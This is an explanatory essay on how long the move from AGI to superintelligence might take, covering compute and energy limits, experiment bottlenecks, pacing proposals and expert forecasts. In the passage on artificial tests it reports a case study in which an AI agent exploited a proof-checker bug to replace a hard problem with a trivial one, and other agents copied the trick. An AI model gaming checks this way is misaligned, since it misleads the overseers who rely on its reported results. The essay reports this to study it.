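Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it if its models improve, or are expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

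But a company could cross that threshold and then stay at double speed for years. In a closed loop, AI would do the research that produces better AI, and the better AI would do the next round without people directing it. If the loop were strong enough to cause an explosion, the pace would keep rising. Suppose AECI scores rose four times as fast in 2027 as they did before October 2025, and eight times as fast in early 2028, while chips and staff grew no faster than before. That would be hard to explain without a feedback loop, unless researchers had discovered something as important as reasoning models.

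If the pace stayed at double, the evidence would be harder to interpret. Better AI would be speeding up AI research, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the pace fell back towards normal, AI would probably have helped Anthropic use up the easier improvements sooner.

To separate AI's contribution from other causes, a company could give similar research teams the same chips but different generations of AI, and compare how much each team improved the training of a new model. To test whether AI can drive its own improvement, the company could let agents choose the problems, run the experiments and train a successor, then have the successor repeat the process with the same computing power. If the second round produced an equal improvement in less time, AI would be driving its own improvement at an increasing pace, at least at that scale. The test would have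 to use large models, because the method that agents found in April worked well in a small experiment but not at full size.

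## Limits that could stretch the transition to decades

Even if AI did all the research on its own successors, it would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments. If these ran short, the transition could take decades, regardless of how long it took in chess. The case for this is strongest if computing power stops growing and researchers can't find much better algorithms without more of it.

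On Greenblatt's scale, getting from a strong professional to well above the best human takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If computing power stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, this would take just under ten years. If algorithms improved by only 12 per cent a year, about a tenth of that pace in orders of magnitude, it would take more than ninety years.

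### Four pathways and their frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They could discover a new paradigm, such as a different kind of network or training method. Many AGIs could form a collective far more capable than any of its members. Or AI could improve itself recursively, by writing better code, producing training data for the next model, or dividing work among specialists and using the resources saved to run more of them.

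AI could progress along several pathways at once, so an obstacle on one needn't stop the others. If individual models stopped improving near human level, for instance, developers could still run millions of copies at many times human speed. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that this was superintelligence, but they say nobody knows how much nearly identical models gain from working together.

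They list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress:

| Friction | How it slows progress | Main pathways affected | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Models outgrow the supply of good new data | Scaling | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Economic and natural resources | Investment, chips or energy can't keep growing | Scaling, collectives, recursive improvement | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
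| Limits of today's neural networks | Training larger ones stops helping | Scaling | A new paradigm |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | New paradigms | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Scaling | Learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability well above human level | Scaling, recursive improvement | AI that helps to write and run tests |
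| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies hold AI back | Potentially all four | Competition between companies and countries |

Some pathways also have their own problems. Larger collectives need more coordination, and a new paradigm may show its value only at a scale that takes a lot of money and engineering to reach.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how strong each friction will be, but they suspect that the growing difficulty of research may be a minor one. Chip progress required 18 times as many researchers, and training that many people takes years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after just over a year. The extra AI researchers would speed up only the thinking, because they would still have to run experiments.

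The abstraction barrier could be more serious. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's models are similarly confined to our concepts, they may master everything people already know how to test and then slow down. This is only a thought experiment, though, and few people could have got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either, since it took scientists more than two centuries.

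### Chips, energy and money

AI computing power is still growing fast, but more slowly than a few years ago. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

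At this rate of growth, the takeoff would not last decades. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this growth would multiply effective compute by 7.5 each year. The 4.6 orders of magnitude would then take 5.3 years, only about eight months longer than at tenfold growth.

The world's stock of computing power would grow much more slowly if chip sales stalled. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far add up to only about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If sales then stayed level, the stock would take 15 years to grow tenfold, even if no chip were ever retired. If chips last five years, the stock would level off at about three times its starting size.

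A shortage of money could cause such a stall. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Spending can keep growing quickly only if AI revenue also grows quickly, or if lenders and investors expect it to.

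Energy is a more distant limit. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. At today's efficiency, a hundred times as much computing power would need thousands of gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as the whole world consumes. More efficient chips would reduce this, but they would have to improve a great deal to support several more orders of magnitude of computing power.

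So far these pressures haven't stopped construction. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, which gives companies a strong reason to keep building. In the short run, however, that demand could slow research, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

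Chips' useful output can also grow faster than their raw computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold. Improving memory and the connections between chips can partly make up for slower growth in raw power, but Genewein and colleagues point out that memory and connections can also become bottlenecks.

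### Experiments and feedback that take time

Some parts of research take the same time however clever the researcher is. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for an experiment. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 years. If AI does it a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over a year. When 10 per cent of the work can't go any faster, the whole project can speed up at most tenfold.

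A better researcher might also need fewer experiments, or run them side by side. If AI cut the year of waiting to six months, the limit would rise to twentyfold. But some waits can't be shortened. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, and a larger trial would give a more precise answer but not an earlier one. Simulations can sometimes replace an experiment, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate a new organism or long-term weather precisely enough.

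A bottleneck of this kind limits how much AI can speed up research, but doesn't make research slower than it is today. If getting from AGI to superintelligence would take about five years at today's pace, waiting for experiments wouldn't stretch that to 20. The transition would last decades only if the remaining research would take people much longer than five years, or if something else slowed it down. For example, if the research would take people 200 years and AI could speed it up only tenfold, the transition would last 20 years.

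AI research involves less waiting than medicine or engineering. Its experiments run on computers, and a new model takes weeks or months to train. If each generation of models took three months and could start only after the previous one finished, ten generations would take two and a half years, and 80 would take two decades.

For some abilities, waiting for feedback could take longer than training. A coding model's program can be tested within seconds, but it may take years to find out whether an AI's plan for a factory was good. Running a thousand copies of the AI would produce a thousand results, but it would still have to wait for the first ones before it could improve its plans. If each round takes two years, ten rounds take twenty years. Such delays could hold back superintelligence if the definition requires AI to be better than people at nearly everything and AI can't learn these abilities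 from historical records or simulations.

Developers could train on quicker, artificial tests instead, but AI may learn to exploit the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. AI might therefore help police such tests, but people will have less time to find the flaws if AI improves faster.

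### The twenty-years argument

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 online essay about recursive self-improvement (RSI), combines several of these limits into a timeline. It distinguishes reasoning from learning. Language models can produce text 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but according to the essay they acquire deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. AI could take over training without making it much faster, because most of that time is spent waiting for chips to finish their computations.

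The essay then assumes that growth in computing power will slow from 2028, and slow sharply from about 2032, when old chips start to be retired almost as fast as new ones arrive. Manufacturers can't quickly get more skilled workers or more of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. According to the essay, AGI that learns so slowly would have no great advantage over people in inventing the better learning methods that superintelligence needs. A commenter argued that over 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing power, in which case algorithmic progress would slow too.

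In this scenario robots end the shortage by building more robots, factories and eventually chips:

| Step | Time it takes | Reached in |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build the next model by itself | Starting point | 2028–2032 |
| AGI makes robots useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Robot industry can support as much chip-building as human industry | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Computing power is a thousand times greater | About 10 years | 2044–2050 |

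The last step assumes that the robot industry doubles every year, which would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years. Training would then be a thousand times as fast, and inventions that would have taken centuries would take months. The steps add up to 15 to 18 years, slightly less than the title suggests.

The essay shows how takeoff could last almost two decades, but its author presents this as an upper bound and doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. Someone could invent a better learning method at any time, and the author gives a 50 per cent chance that takeoff will happen by 2032.

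The claim that AGI would have little advantage in research is the most doubtful step. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI that is well short of AGI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If they are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, AI will have several years to look for better learning methods before the sharp slowdown of 2032. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing when METR measured its progress, so we can't tell how much AI would discover with a fixed supply of chips.

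Commenters on the essay also questioned the predicted slowdown in the growth of computing power. One pointed to Nvidia's plans for faster chips in 2028 and argued that manufacturers would build more factories once they saw the shortage coming. Someone replied that transistors no longer shrink much, and that each new generation of chips needs more time on the scarce printing machines. Epoch AI's figures can't settle this, because the slowdown isn't expected to start until 2028.

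The author remarked that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in some sense took more than 60 years to invent. A commenter answered that nobody could have used a transformer until computers were fast enough, so the long wait doesn't show that the idea was hard to find. That objection is fair, but it also supports the claim that new algorithms often have to wait for better hardware.

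Commenters thought the robot industry would start growing sooner, because investors would put money into it before robots became profitable, as they did with AI data centres. The timeline depends more on the assumption that the industry doubles every year. If doubling took two years, the last step would take 20 years and the whole sequence 25 to 28. If it took six months, the whole sequence would take 10 to 13 years.

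### Slow effects on the world

Even if AI's abilities grew quickly, they might take a long time to change the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the last two decades, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work from 2028.

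On the classic fast view of the transition, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't accelerate far until machines also do the physical work of making chips, power plants and robots. Technology then improves more gradually and visibly, but still transforms the world within years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

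Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about extinction from AI expect no takeoff. They think that AI scientists would speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down. Many of them expect AGI within a few years, so in Cotra's view they disagree with more worried people mainly about what happens afterwards. Part of this disagreement comes from how people define AGI. Cotra notes that those who expect it within a year or two often have a weaker version in mind, and the weaker the version, the longer it takes to get to superintelligence.

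Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have called AI a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this as the idea that AGI's effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and could arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. It is reasonable to expect such delays, because hospitals have to test new treatments, regulators have to approve them, and companies have to reorganise before a new tool saves them much work.

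But superintelligence could also speed up adoption. It could write the software that connects a new system to an old one, teach every employee individually and design products that need little training. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to everyone in a company, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But superintelligence couldn't make a five-year drug trial finish early or force a government to approve the result. Adoption would probably become much faster in software, but much less so in medicine or construction.

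Slow adoption also does little to delay superintelligence directly, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Its main effect is to reduce their revenue, so they can't afford as many chips for the next model. This would matter most if AI progress depended mainly on scaling.

### Deliberate delay

People could also choose to slow AI down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

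On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate human text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

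The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

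Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how far such waits would push back the two AI milestones that come before superintelligence, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself:

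| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Most of the delay also comes before the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, which is AGI on a strict definition. The time from that point to superintelligence grows by only about nine days with the shorter wait and about three weeks with the longer one. These figures are rough because they come from comparing two separate analyses.

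Amodei hopes slowing down could gain an extra year or two. If the delay to superintelligence keeps growing in proportion to the waiting period, even a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months for every new model. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, because making superintelligence safe may take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

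The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If AGI arrived in 2028 and an agreement then held until 2040, the transition would take twelve years, even if it were technically possible in one. Genewein and colleagues think effective international coordination may be unrealistic, since countries that hold back risk falling behind economically and militarily. But they expect that a large, visible accident could change public opinion enough to make further scaling politically impossible.

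## What forecasters and researchers expect

The length of takeoff depends on technical, economic and political conditions that no single model covers, so some people have forecast it directly. Their forecasts range from under a year to several decades, and the longest come from large surveys of AI researchers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance that machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years, and within thirty. "Vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, according to the full wording in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert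 Survey on Progress in AI*.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked something similar in 2012 and 2013, for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their starting point was lower, a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and their end point was a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

| Survey | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
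|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 10 per cent | 75 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |

The AI Impacts figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but each saw only some of the questions, and 282 answered this one. It got 371 answers in 2022 and 214 in 2016.

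If we treat the two 2023 medians as points on one curve, the chance reaches 50 per cent between 17 and 24 years after high-level machine intelligence, depending on the curve's shape. That range includes the 21-year chess interval. This is the best support among forecasts for a two-decade takeoff.

Respondents may not have thought the question through, though. Suppose hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the rates Genewein and colleagues use. If machines already did every task more cheaply than people, the cost of using them would then fall about 20-fold within two years, even if they got no better at anything. That arguably counts as "vastly cheaper", yet the median respondent gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance.

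The answers also fit badly with those to a related question. Other respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. Their median was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. It is hard to see how machines could do that without being vastly better or vastly cheaper than people, so the chance of vastly better machines should be at least as high, but over thirty years it was 20 points lower.

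The form of the question may also lengthen the estimates. When Grace and colleagues asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half gave numbers of years for fixed probabilities, which implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The superintelligence question uses only the first form. If the effect were as large there, the second form would give about nine to twelve years instead of 17 to 24.

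Between 2022 and 2023, when GPT-4 was released, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The forecasts of what would happen afterwards did not change. Perhaps respondents didn't think that faster progress before that point implied faster progress after it. They may also have just picked a round number that seemed cautious.

Survey results depend on who answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90 per cent among people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, but 50 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers. People who expect AGI to matter are more likely to attend such a conference. They may also be more likely to answer a survey about it, and only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did so.

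This bias is probably modest in the AI Impacts surveys. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had somewhat fewer citations and less experience, but neither citations nor experience predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. The comparison can't rule out differences in opinion unrelated to a person's career. Respondents also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of their answers to the two-year question ranged from 1 to 25 per cent.

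### Metaculus on the gap

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter transition. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), they estimate the time from "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Weak AGI only has to pass a short list of tests, which is much less than doing a professional's whole job. In October 2025, the median estimate of 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. About a year earlier, the median was 42.2 months.

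The Metaculus forecast for the length of the transition covers a wide range. In July 2025 its median was 29.9 months, with a quarter of the probability below eight months, a quarter above ten years and about 12 per cent above 50 years. That put the chance of a transition of two decades or more somewhere between 12 and 25 per cent.

A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), covers the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", which only has to answer questions. The median forecast was 19.1 months in early 2025 and 22.4 months that October. It makes sense that these forecasts are shorter than the other question's, since an oracle doesn't have to act in the world.

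Forecasters on Metaculus gave superintelligence about a 45 per cent chance of arriving within two years of AGI, compared with 10 per cent from the surveyed researchers. The disagreement is larger than the gap between those figures, because the forecasters start from a much weaker machine, which should make the transition longer. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers had to imagine AI *vastly* better than people, starting from AI that already outperformed people at every task. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus probably also follow AI more closely, and take fast takeoff more seriously, than the average machine-learning researcher.

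### Positions in late 2026

Most well-known forecasters predict when superintelligence will arrive, but not how long after AGI. An early date still limits that gap, because today's AI isn't yet AGI on most definitions. If superintelligence arrives within four years, the transition can't take longer than four years. A late date is less informative, since AGI may also arrive late.

Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest timelines to superintelligence in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He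 expects it to come from a rapid intelligence explosion, a considerable change from his earlier view that takeoff would last a few years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. His main reason is AI's success in mathematics, which he thinks will carry over to AI research. AI has produced few of the new concepts that mathematicians value most, but AI companies mostly want any method that makes training work better, so persistence and wide knowledge count for more. As an example, Patel cites a researcher he knows who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

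In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel repeats his older view that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. He doesn't think they could do most office work even if companies used them properly, so his forecast depends on AI research supplying those abilities within a few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their differences in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo, like the rest of the AI Futures Project, thinks AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. He expects the resulting faster progress to remove limitations such as models' need for large amounts of data. Erdil gives this only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years. He doubts that better software alone, on a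 fixed stock of chips and data, could sustain the feedback loop through many orders of magnitude. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, doubts that AI is heading towards general superintelligence, as well as how soon it could arrive. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models dramatically different in nature. He suspects that researchers at AI companies conclude too much from how quickly the engineering is improving.

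The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports longer forecasts. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasts cover only AGI and don't estimate how long superintelligence would take after it.

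| Who | Forecast | What it is a forecast of |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers don't slow down | AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people could hardly compete with or control |
| Patel | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50 per cent before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert |
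| Erdil | About 20 per cent before 2029 | AI more competent than any human expert |
| Erdil | Median of 2040 | Full automation |
| Mowshowitz | A "substantial chance" in 2027 | AI that can fully automate AI research, or do all digital tasks |
| Lambert | Superhuman within a few years | Engineering for large clusters of chips, but not general superintelligence |
| Expert panel | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job |

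Some of these people would disagree less if they defined their terms the same way. Patel's superintelligence only has to equal the best expert in each field, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project calls "top-expert-dominating AI". Under the project's definitions, Patel's date of 2030 could therefore mark the start of takeoff. Cotra's point that less demanding definitions of AGI make takeoff look longer applies here too.

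The panel's date may be late for a different reason. Its definition requires AGI to cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and the question was when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which people might argue about for years after the technology arrived. Different definitions don't explain the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because they gave very different probabilities for the same event.

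### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecast in AI was about chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match.

Optimists have repeatedly expected AI to advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its results show little about how accurate careful forecasters are.

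Lately, careful forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In October 2023 the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. It took less than three. In late 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

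Forecasters have underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they have been too optimistic about physical work. In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by about 2022. In November 2026 Erdil still listed folding laundry at roughly human speed among his predictions for the coming year. Anyone who defines superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything has to forecast both kinds of task.

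Forecasts for a single year have been fairly good. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But we can't use this accuracy to decide whom to believe about takeoff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still disagree about what happens once AI does its own research.

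### What weight forecasts deserve

Nobody can score a forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence until AGI arrives. The Metaculus questions could in principle stay open until the 2150s or later, so forecasters get no feedback on their answers and have little reason to update them.

Several recent forecasts also draw on the same evidence, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Patel cites it, the AI Futures Project moved its dates in response to it, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another reaction to it. Mowshowitz thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the speed-up themselves. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several of these forecasts would have to change together, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations of a short takeoff.

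Measurements deserve more weight than any forecast in judging how fast AI is improving now, since the good forecasts mostly start from them. But no one has yet measured AI research done without people, or how much harder progress becomes above human level. The surveys don't help with these questions, because respondents in 2023 had no better evidence on them than anyone else, and much less than we have now. So I would give their estimate of two decades little weight, and treat Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts mainly as examples of what follows from different assumptions about the feedback loop.

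Forecasts could be most useful on questions that nobody can measure, such as whether investors will keep paying for chips or governments will slow AI down, but forecasters have done worse on these questions. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a detailed scenario of what AI would be like in 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but most of its political and cultural predictions didn't.

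Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability. Kokotajlo and Erdil ended up close to this position, agreeing that the difference between 20 per cent and over 50 per cent isn't huge and that either figure is high enough to need a plan.
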